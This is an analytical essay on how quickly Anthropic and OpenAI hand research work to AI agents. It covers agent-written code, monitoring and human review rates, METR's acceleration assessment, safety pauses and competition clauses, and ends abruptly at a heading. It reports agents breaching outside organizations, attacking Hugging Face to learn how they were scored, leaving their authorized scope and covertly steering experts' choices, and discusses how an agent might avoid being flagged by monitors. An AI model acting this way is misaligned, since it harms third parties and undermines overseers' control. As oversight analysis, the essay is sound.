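Anthropic and OpenAI have published enough about their own use of agents to test whether labs adopt technology as slowly as most firms do. If they did, agents would still be doing only a small part of the labs' research. At Anthropic, agents took over most of the coding in little more than a year. At both companies, automated systems do nearly all the safety monitoring of agents. People still make the largest decisions, but agents make a growing number of the smaller ones.

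### Work: code and running time

Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic put the share above 80% in May 2026, and Pistillo and colleagues cite a company announcement that put it above 90% in November. Electric motors started from a similarly low share and took about twenty years to supply half the mechanical drive in American factories, while Claude passed 80% of Anthropic's merged code in fifteen months. This comparison is fairer than one with the Census Bureau's surveys because both figures measure a share of the work.

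Anthropic counts lines of code, and people probably typed less than the fifth that it doesn't attribute to Claude. Other software generated some of those lines automatically, and Claude wrote some that Anthropic's records missed. Company leaders had also estimated that Claude wrote at least 90% of Anthropic's code, but they were including scripts and experimental code. The November and May figures both count merged code, so the rise between them is probably real.

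Claude's share of Anthropic's code overstates how much of its old work the company has delegated. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, it produced 6.4 times the engineer's old daily output. At most 1 of that 6.4 can have replaced code the engineer used to write, so at least 5.4 is extra code, which also needs checking. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, a job that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years.

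OpenAI counts eight hours of agent running time as one agent workday. Before June 2026, the agents in its research organization together ran for less time than its staff worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's September report. Infobae puts the October figure at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May.

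The August and October figures may be in different units. If the October figure of 5.7 is per calendar day and researchers work five days out of seven, it equals about 8 per working day, or 2.6 times the August figure. Pistillo and colleagues treat the 5.7 as a ratio to human workdays, which would make it 1.8 times the August figure. Agent use grew quickly either way, but an agent that runs all day and fails adds as much to the total as one that succeeds. A single project can also distort the total. Pistillo and colleagues note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, a mathematical question about how fluids flow. That comes to about 110,000 agent workdays.

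Spending is a better guide to how far agents have spread among researchers, because OpenAI reports median use as well as the heaviest use. The table shows daily use per researcher, valued at the prices outside customers pay. The September figures come from Udinmwen and the others from OpenAI.

| 2026 | Median researcher | Researcher at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | Over $600 a day | Over $7,000 a day |
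| September | $1,500 a day | $11,000 a day |
| October | $2,400 a day | $23,000 a day |

At the start of the year, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. Some of the growth since August could come from a switch to more expensive models, which would raise these figures even if researchers asked for no more work. The gap between the columns shows that OpenAI also has early and late adopters. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that by mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth at least sixteen.

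Staff at these two companies went from light to constant use of AI in months, while executives at ordinary firms reported using it for an hour and a half a week. The slow-adoption argument therefore doesn't describe how these companies delegate the work itself.

### Review: how much of it people still do

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Two automated monitors watch them. The first checks every action before the agent carries it out. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that this monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. The second monitor reviews the agents' activity afterwards. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people.

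Pistillo and colleagues use these numbers to estimate how much agent activity reaches a human safety reviewer. Anthropic doesn't publish the total number of transcripts, but it has disclosed that the second monitor flags one or two in every thousand, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* also reports. The rest is arithmetic:

- If 100,000 flagged transcripts are one in a thousand, agents produce 100 million transcripts a week. If they are two in a thousand, agents produce 50 million.
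- People review 50 of these. That is between one in two million and one in a million, or 0.00005% to 0.0001%.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's own reporting that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its coding agents' sessions received further review. They conclude that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

This estimate leaves out people who look at some of the other 99.99%. Researchers who use the agents read results, correct mistakes and stop sessions that go wrong. Engineers check code before it is merged, and Anthropic describes this review as a new bottleneck, so they evidently still do a lot of it.

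The 50 cases aren't a random sample either, because the monitors pick out what looks most dangerous. If the monitors work well, those cases could include most of the serious problems. But if an agent can avoid being flagged, people could read all 100,000 flagged transcripts and still miss what it did.

It is harder to measure how closely researchers watch their agents. Anthropic reports that its staff correct, redirect or take over from Claude less often than they did a year ago, even on the most complex tasks. The company treats this as evidence that Claude's code works, but the same decline would appear if staff had stopped looking so closely. Pistillo and colleagues quote a warning from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 that "teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand."

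Dedicated reviewers can also be slow compared with the agents they review. Anthropic's reviewers almost always get to a transcript within a week. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours.

Apollo Research has planted faults in records of agents' work to see what Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors miss. Pistillo and colleagues say that no one has reported a comparable test of the people who handle the flagged cases, and point out that US airports routinely test their security staff this way, by adding fake weapons to the X-ray images screeners check.

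People may also judge an agent's advice poorly when they do read it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), published by Anthropic, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied how agents influence experts' judgement calls about research. As mentioned earlier, Pistillo and colleagues report that people chose the option their agent covertly favoured 86% of the time. How much the agent influenced them depends on how often they would have chosen that option anyway. If each choice was between two equally good options and the experimenters picked the favoured one at random, people deciding alone would have chosen it half the time, so the agent would have changed about 36 decisions in every hundred. If people already tended to prefer the favoured option, the agent changed fewer.

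The experiment gave agents a hidden assignment, which most agents at a lab presumably don't have. Its result still matters because a person's approval is often the last check left once agents do the work and automated monitors review it.

### Decisions: what "leads" means

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* gives the starting point as 1% in March. Leading is AL4 on Epoch AI's scale, so a person still supervises the task and approves the result. Claude worked at AL3 or above in more than 90% of the research, so it collaborated without leading in at least 64%. Anthropic did not find Claude working fully autonomously in any area it measured.

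Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings from Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. If the models overrated Claude's contribution, the index would be too high. The index could also rise if staff began to describe Claude's part in their work in more detail.

The speed of the rise is also hard to interpret, because the 26% is the share of tasks past a threshold. A task might move from AL3 to AL4 because a researcher now gives the agent one instruction during it instead of three, even though the agent decides only slightly more than before. If many tasks were close to the threshold in February, modest improvements could have moved a quarter of the research across it by August.

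In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the 26%, that companies increasingly hand over important high-level decisions, including safety assessments and decisions to deploy a model. The figure doesn't support this, because at AL4 a person still approves the result. The scale also comes from a list of research tasks that omits safety-critical decisions such as whether to relax the monitoring of agents, as Pistillo and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere. Later in the report they give a more cautious reading, which fits the evidence better. They call decision-making the least advanced part of the handoff, and accept that people still set the broad directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They add only that people plausibly no longer have to make the granular decisions within an AI-led task.

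OpenAI describes a similar division of work. Its staff choose what to study, which findings to follow up, and when to scale up a system, stop work on it or release it. OpenAI measures agents' high-level planning by the number of tokens they write, so its finding that they do very little is less informative than it looks. A recommendation to use the 5:1 design takes only a few tokens, while code for six versions of a model takes thousands.

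OpenAI's November report also covered who had the main ideas behind its recent models. Researchers in pretraining, the first stage of training a model, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, Infobae reports that they developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was human but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. This is weak evidence of a trend, because a few people were recalling their own contributions. But it shows one way agents can gain influence over the direction of research without any manager giving them that authority.

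Anthropic has tested whether Claude could choose the next step in an investigation better than the company's researchers. It deliberately chose 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and the decision left room for improvement. It showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude that could see how the session ended then compared the models' suggestions with the researchers' choices. It preferred the best model's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. In another 127 cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A lab could therefore gain by asking an agent for a second opinion, but would lose many good decisions if it always took the agent's advice.

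The smaller ZGCM team, whose attention experiment was described earlier, also kept model design largely under human control. Its nine core contributors gave 99 ratings of how autonomously agents worked, and no contributor rated model design above level 3.

The slow-adoption argument is therefore stronger for decisions. Narayanan told Cotra that evidence of rapid deference to AI would change his views, and the 26% figure is only part of that evidence. But a researcher who supervises a task and can reject its result has not deferred to AI, unless approval has become a formality.

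Labs have also not publicly committed to keeping most of these decisions with humans. Pistillo and colleagues cite a November filing with the US securities regulator in which Anthropic says it is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not specified which ones.

### The limits of self-reported figures

Nearly all these figures come from companies that sell the agents they describe. Anthropic was also preparing to offer shares to the public in November, and investors may value a company more if its product can do much of the company's research. But the same figures could lead governments to impose restrictions, so it isn't obvious whether a company would want to overstate or understate them.

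Each lab also chooses what to publish. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at different types of task but not automation levels. Anthropic reports automation levels, but only as company-wide totals. Readers therefore cannot tell which company delegates more, or whether either delegates more when the other is close behind. They also cannot use either company's figures to estimate delegation at labs that publish less.

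Some of the metrics will soon stop being useful. Once Claude writes more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code, that share can rise by less than ten percentage points, however much authority the company gives its agents. None of the published totals measures how much computing power an agent can use without asking, which matters more to how dangerous the agent could be.

Outsiders have had only limited opportunities to check. In October 2026, METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Pistillo and colleagues call this the most extensive independent assessment so far, but note that most of the decisive evidence was redacted and that a planned check of the computing power used for safety was dropped partway through. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company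 with access comparable to its employees'. If these evaluators can publish their findings, they could report details that company-wide averages don't show, such as whether people who approve agents' proposals ever reject them.

### Why labs move faster, and what still slows them

Labs get new agents before anyone else because they build them. In its report on an August 2025 survey of 132 of its engineers and researchers, Anthropic (2025) counted itself among the earliest adopters of AI. Its researchers were using Mythos Preview before outsiders had access. Ordinary firms can only start planning how to use a model once they have access to it, and by then the lab may have used it for weeks.

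A lab also doesn't pay the market price for its own models. At list prices, an outside firm would pay about $600,000 over 250 working days to match the median OpenAI researcher's rate of use in October. Few employers would spend that much on software for one employee, especially before knowing whether it helped. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run the models, although it gives up other uses of the chips.

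Much of a lab's work already takes place in software. An agent can change a program, run it and find out within minutes whether it works, and an engineer can undo the change. Few tasks in a hospital or a shop are so easy to score, or do so little harm when an attempt fails. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it a program that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that these figures don't mean real training would speed up by the same amount.

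No customer or regulator has to approve this internal use either, so a researcher can start giving an agent a new kind of task the same day. Labs have also begun to reorganize around agents. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as researchers turned to agents instead, and one team stopped holding the sessions and moved on to other improvements. That change was much easier to make than replacing a factory building, which owners had to do to get the full benefit of electric motors.

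Other changes have been harder. Anthropic reports that its staff, working with Claude, now produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Someone has to choose among them, and the company still thinks people are better at judging which problems matter. Agents are also better at some parts of the work than others. Udinmwen reports that from August to October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at an estimated 69% of communication tasks but only 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

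Claude sessions at Anthropic spend roughly 80% of their time waiting for human input, which is the clearest sign that people still slow the agents down. Much of that wait may have little to do with careful oversight. If an agent works from noon until five and gets its next instruction at nine the following morning, it has waited 16 of 21 hours, or 76% of the time, even if the researcher needed only ten minutes to read the results and reply.

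A lab could recover those hours by having someone on duty at night to answer agents' questions. Letting the agents continue without an answer would be cheaper, but they would then make the overnight decisions themselves.

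## Does delegation pay, and do failures make laboratories pull back?

Letting agents keep working overnight helps a lab only if it saves more time than the agents' mistakes waste. The rate at which the lab's models improve is a better guide to this than the staff's own estimates, because people who work with AI can misjudge how much it helps them. That rate falls when agents botch work and people have to redo it. METR examined the rate at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Delegation under human supervision therefore seems to save time overall.

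Failures have also made labs pull back, though the pauses with known lengths lasted only weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training and testing in 2026 after their agents accessed systems without permission. By October, OpenAI's researchers were using agents more heavily than they had in August.

### A doubled pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on 11 weeks of access, from 12 August to 29 October. METR's staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on training, headcount and spending on agents, and they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

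The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, which also considered evidence it could not publish, judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

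The result depends a good deal on the method used to analyse the benchmarks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's methods, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other labs. An estimate of 1.1 would mean that Anthropic's pace had hardly changed.

The estimated acceleration also depends on which models are included. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR had data on three unreleased models that finished training between July and October. Anthropic's safety document for Haiku 5.5, a released model, had put the acceleration at 1.7, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models alone could be read as showing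 a single jump with Mythos and the old rate of progress otherwise. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Three models is a small sample, but if the trend had been one lucky jump, progress across them should have slowed toward the old rate.

METR is confident that Anthropic did not speed up by increasing its training computation faster than before. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, then on that estimate Anthropic would now be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI adds the other 0.8.

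Most of this gain came from agents helping people. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly through assistance and much less through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw some signs that autonomous work will soon play a larger role. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who described METR's findings similarly and wrote that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

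METR's finding is therefore strong evidence against the view that agents are too unreliable to be worth using. Whether a lab should remove the people who remain depends on how often unreviewed work contains a flaw and what the flaw later costs, as in the break-even calculation above. A rising benchmark score doesn't show either of these. A model could also score well on AECI after an agent had corrupted its training in a way the benchmarks don't measure.

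### How much faster the researchers would have to work

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra, who now works at METR, did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

In Cotra's calculation, models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because researchers find methods that get more out of the same computing power. AI research agents mainly help with the methods. If better methods supplied half of past improvement and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of improvement to double. If they supplied two-thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. She uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about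 the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it.

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so the rate at which a lab develops new methods grows with the square root of each. Without extra chips, a lab would need four times the labour to double that rate and nine times to triple it.

Finally, researchers who work faster also use up the easy ideas faster, so after several months at the new pace, each further improvement takes more work to find. Cotra guesses that AI may by then have to multiply labour by about ten. She compares this to every researcher at Anthropic living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

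In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's employees similarly estimated that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR considered these answers very weak evidence because employees gave them with little effort and an individual's gain need not speed up the whole company. METR (2026) had already criticized Anthropic in a May review for relying on a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

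Other researchers doubted much smaller figures. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, spells out what a fourfold gain would mean. If AI quadrupled the speed of Anthropic's labour, the company would do equally well without its AI systems if every technical employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings, reading and thinking. The post calls a gain of this size very unlikely for Mythos, the model then in use.

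A tenfold gain is hard to reconcile with the way Anthropic's staff describe their work. Under the speed-up formula used earlier, a researcher can become ten times as fast only if no more than a tenth of the old work is still done at human speed, even if agents do the rest instantly. Anthropic's researchers still specify and supervise most of what their agents do, which looks like more than a tenth. Agents may also be doing useful work that nobody would have tried before, which the formula leaves out. If that work doesn't explain the gap, then either the pace has less than doubled or Cotra's model overstates the labour needed to double it. Her agreement with the staff polls does not settle the matter, since she gives ten only as a rough guess and says that a much higher or lower number is plausible.

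### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

The size of the acceleration has a practical consequence. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing the risks of its models, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress." As Cotra summarizes the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic meets the threshold when two conditions hold:

1. The company observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
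2. It is plausible that the automation of research caused this, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Anthropic was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the overall factor exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two."

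METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In September, the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. At the start of November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra interprets METR's assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met that threshold.

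The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters very little for safety, and none of the methods can measure it. Two other uncertainties are large enough to change the answer, and one is the choice of baseline. The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, whereas METR's is the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR warns that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If it was, the present pace could be double METR's baseline without being double the policy's.

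The second uncertainty is how much of the acceleration AI must have caused. If AI caused 80% of a doubling, it raised the pace by 80%, and other causes accounted for the rest. A strict reader of the policy could say that AI has not yet doubled the pace. Cotra's reading is more natural for a rule meant to give early warning, because the condition requires only that the cause be plausible. METR's estimate may also be too low, because some growth rates had risen again shortly before the assessment ended, and AECI has at times understated how much a new model could do in practice.

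Outsiders can't resolve this dispute, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Cotra notes that the redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. The public can therefore see some of the evidence that Anthropic is moving faster, but has to take METR's word that delegation is the main reason. METR acknowledges this, and adds that its staff and Anthropic's were both very unsure how to combine the evidence.

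McCandlish defended the redactions, saying that explaining what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where the company stands against its policy. In that analysis, even a general description of how Anthropic separated AI's contribution from everything else would be more useful than another estimate near two.

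### What the labs stopped

The gains at Anthropic came in the same year as several serious failures. The dates below for OpenAI's August pauses come from its *Path to Astra* (2026) and from *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models* (Press Trust of India, 2026) covers September, and *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) covers GPT-6.1 Astra. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Anthropic's measures. Several of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model tries tasks and is rewarded for doing them well.

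| Date in 2026 | What happened | What the lab stopped | Duration and resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April, disclosed 30 July | Three Claude models breached three outside organizations during badly configured security tests. | By 31 August, Anthropic had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments. | The pause in training environments was for several weeks. |
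| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents taking a security test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. | OpenAI paused reinforcement learning aimed at preparing its latest models for release, and held back its largest planned run. | The general pause lasted two weeks. The large run restarted on 28 August. |
| 7 August | OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of concern for cyberattacks. | OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter controls. | OpenAI began a limited release of Astra on 3 September. |
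| 20 September | An agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot that should have been out of its reach. | OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. | OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards. |
| Reported 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. | OpenAI shelved the public release planned for October. | OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. |

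OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would score them.

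News agencies disagree about what prompted the September pause. The Press Trust of India, following OpenAI's report, attributes it to the agent that contacted the chatbot. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), attributes it to earlier incidents in which agents probed US government websites. The chatbot incident caused little visible harm, so if it prompted the pause, OpenAI stopped a great deal of work over a warning sign rather than because its agents had affected someone powerful.

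### Tests, training and delegated research

None of the failures in the table clearly arose while an agent was doing research for its lab. The breaches by Claude models and the attack on Hugging Face began in security tests, in which a lab asks a model to find ways into computer systems. The chatbot incident happened in training, and the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra appeared in internal tests. A critic could reasonably say that these cases show labs failing to contain dangerous tests, and that an agent asked to compare two attention designs would not have attacked anyone.

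That objection is partly right. A test that invites an agent to break into one system makes the agent more likely to break into another. But labs use closely related models for research, and if METR is right about the motive, those models would have it in research too. Many research tasks come with a score, and an agent that will attack another company to learn how a test is scored might also tamper with the measurements in an experiment. Agents with access to a lab's code and chips would find tampering easier than attacking another company.

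It is also unsurprising that the known failures involve other organizations, since a victim such as Hugging Face can discover an attack and make it public. A flaw in delegated research may have no outside victim, and the lab itself may never trace it to an agent. The lack of public cases of such flaws is therefore only weak evidence that delegated research has gone well.

The September pause affected delegated research most directly. It covered tool use by OpenAI's most capable models, which the company said it was defining broadly, and agents need tools to write code or run experiments. OpenAI therefore seems to have given up some research help from its best models because of a failure that began in training. The other measures in the table stopped particular tests, training runs or releases. They did not make people review agents' research again or reduce the number of decisions agents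 make within a task.

### How costly the pauses were

One reading of this record is that failures hurt labs enough to make them pull back. OpenAI held back its largest training run, stopped a wide range of work in September and shelved a model it had planned to sell within weeks. It shelved the model because of its own tests, before release. The August restrictions on Astra were also a response to what the model might be able to do. These decisions are hard to explain if labs always carry on until someone gets hurt, as the committee does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

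The opposite reading is that labs paused only after outsiders noticed the harm, and then resumed with more agents. The dates partly support this. Anthropic's tests had been going wrong since April, but it didn't disclose the breaches until the end of July or describe its pauses until a month later. OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August, more than a month after the attack on Hugging Face. Even OpenAI's responses to internal warnings came after that attack had drawn attention to the company, so they don't show what it would have done without that attention.

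The median OpenAI researcher's daily use of agents also kept rising after OpenAI paused tool use for its most capable models, and it roughly quadrupled between mid-August and October. The pause may have ended quickly, or researchers may have switched to models it did not cover. Either way, any drop in the typical researcher's use was too brief to appear in the monthly figures. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November suggests that at least some of the paused work had resumed by then, since OpenAI could hardly have tested a coding agent without letting it use tools.

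A lab can responsibly give agents more work after a pause if it has used the pause to improve monitoring and tighten limits on what agents can access. OpenAI made additional safeguards a condition of resuming training after the September incident. But the August pause casts doubt on whether a few weeks are enough. Twenty-three days after OpenAI restarted its largest run, an agent in training again reached something outside the limits the company had set.

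A rough calculation suggests why pauses of this length would not deter a lab. Suppose a lab works at twice its old pace all year and AI supplies 80% of the increase, as METR estimates for Anthropic in October. AI then gives the lab about 42 extra weeks of progress a year, measured at the old pace. A failure that stops all research for two weeks loses four of those weeks, so the lab could have ten such failures a year and still be slightly ahead of where it would be without AI. If the lab worked at three times its old pace and AI's share of the increase stayed the same, it could have nearly 14 such failures before losing all the progress AI had added.

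This calculation leaves out lost sales, lawsuits, damage to a lab's reputation and any harm to other people, and it applies METR's estimate for Anthropic to pauses like OpenAI's. The actual pauses were also narrower than a complete stop, so they probably delayed research less than the calculation assumes. Delay alone therefore gives a fast-moving lab little reason to use fewer agents. The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests a stronger restraint, because a lab can't easily sell an agent that ignores customers' instructions, though agents used only inside the company don't have to satisfy customers.

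METR found no sign that a shortage of ideas, chips or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this conclusion and changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the assessment. If METR is right, agents will save labs more and more research time. Self-interested labs would then have reason to delegate more than they do now, unless failures also became more damaging to them.

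## Is competition the cause?

Competition causes delegation only to the extent that a lab would delegate less if its rivals fell behind or slowed down. No published study has compared delegation at labs under more competitive pressure with delegation at labs under less. Company leaders say they feel that pressure, and some of their written rules change when a rival is close. But several labs held back in 2026 without waiting for the others to do the same.

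### What a lab would delegate without rivals

Labs have at least four reasons besides competition to give agents more work. For each reason, and for competition, the table shows the expected behavior of a lab whose nearest rival is years behind.

| Reason to delegate | What a lab with no close rival would do | What would make it delegate less |
|---|---|---|
| Lower cost | Use agents wherever they do the same job more cheaply than people, including review | More expensive chips |
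| More experiments per researcher | Let agents code and run trials, up to the limit set by its chips | A shortage of chips |
| Belief in AI's benefits | Still hurry, but guard against accidents that would delay the benefits | Doubts about the benefits |
| Safety research | Let agents test and study models, but limit their work on making models more capable | Signs that agents do this research badly or sabotage it |
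| Competitive pressure | Bring back checks that it had dropped to save time | A rival's setback, or a limit that binds every lab |

Saving money probably explains little of the delegation so far. OpenAI still pays the researchers its agents work alongside, so the agents add to its costs. The desire to run more experiments probably explains much more. A lab without rivals would also want to run more experiments, but it could let a finished trial wait two days for someone to read the results.

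Belief in AI's benefits is harder to separate from competition because both give developers a reason to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Someone who believes AI could bring such cures soon might rush even without competitors.

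Amodei also describes current models as a gold mine of insight into building AI well, which is a reason to use them for safety research. But labs also use agents to make their models more capable, so safety research can't be the only reason they delegate.

Labs also face pressure from investors, partly because of competition. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development, while Anthropic was preparing to go public. Investors would want a return even from a lab with no rivals, but they would probably wait longer for it because no other company could take the lab's customers.

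### What people inside the labs say

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark reprinted in full in his newsletter, *Import AI 467*. The signatories wrote that automated AI research could speed up development beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration." Since they expected the acceleration to come from automating research, they came close to saying directly that competition keeps labs delegating research to AI.

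According to Fortune (2026), more than 1,200 people had signed by the next day, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Pistillo and colleagues later counted 1,386 signatories. Many of them can see how their companies make decisions, and some make those decisions themselves.

However, signing the statement committed nobody to do anything. It asks the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the statement asks for preparations and doesn't call for a change of pace now. He also quotes OpenAI's response, which says the world may need to slow down "at some point in the future."

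The statement also doesn't indicate how strong the pressure is. A manager who sincerely feels pressed by a rival might have removed the same check even without the rival, because the check was holding up everyone's work.

### Rules that depend on rivals

A company's written rules are better evidence than an open letter, because the company has to decide in advance how a rival's position would change its own conduct. Putting this in writing may also weaken its reputation for caution.

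Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 and dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor. Facing the same danger with the same safeguards, the company could therefore choose differently depending on how close its rival was. Competition would then be a cause of the decision, though the decision is whether to stop development, not how much work to give agents.

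If every lab adopted the rule, at most one would have to pause at a time, because only one can be well ahead of all the others. In a close race, none would have to pause, even if they all lacked adequate safeguards.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could loosen its requirements, but a single careless lab could still lead it to do so.

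The current wording of these rules may differ, because Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.4 by July 2026 and Axios reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the attack on Hugging Face.

A rule about rivals may also have no effect when it is supposed to apply. Felstead quotes an older commitment in OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. OpenAI and Anthropic remain each other's main rivals, even though the 2026 statement says the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research. OpenAI can decide for itself whether Anthropic counts as such a project.

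Anthropic's rule has not had a clear test either. Its policy may allow it to keep going in a close race, but it paused some training in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was close behind or ahead.

### The value of a lead, and what experts fear

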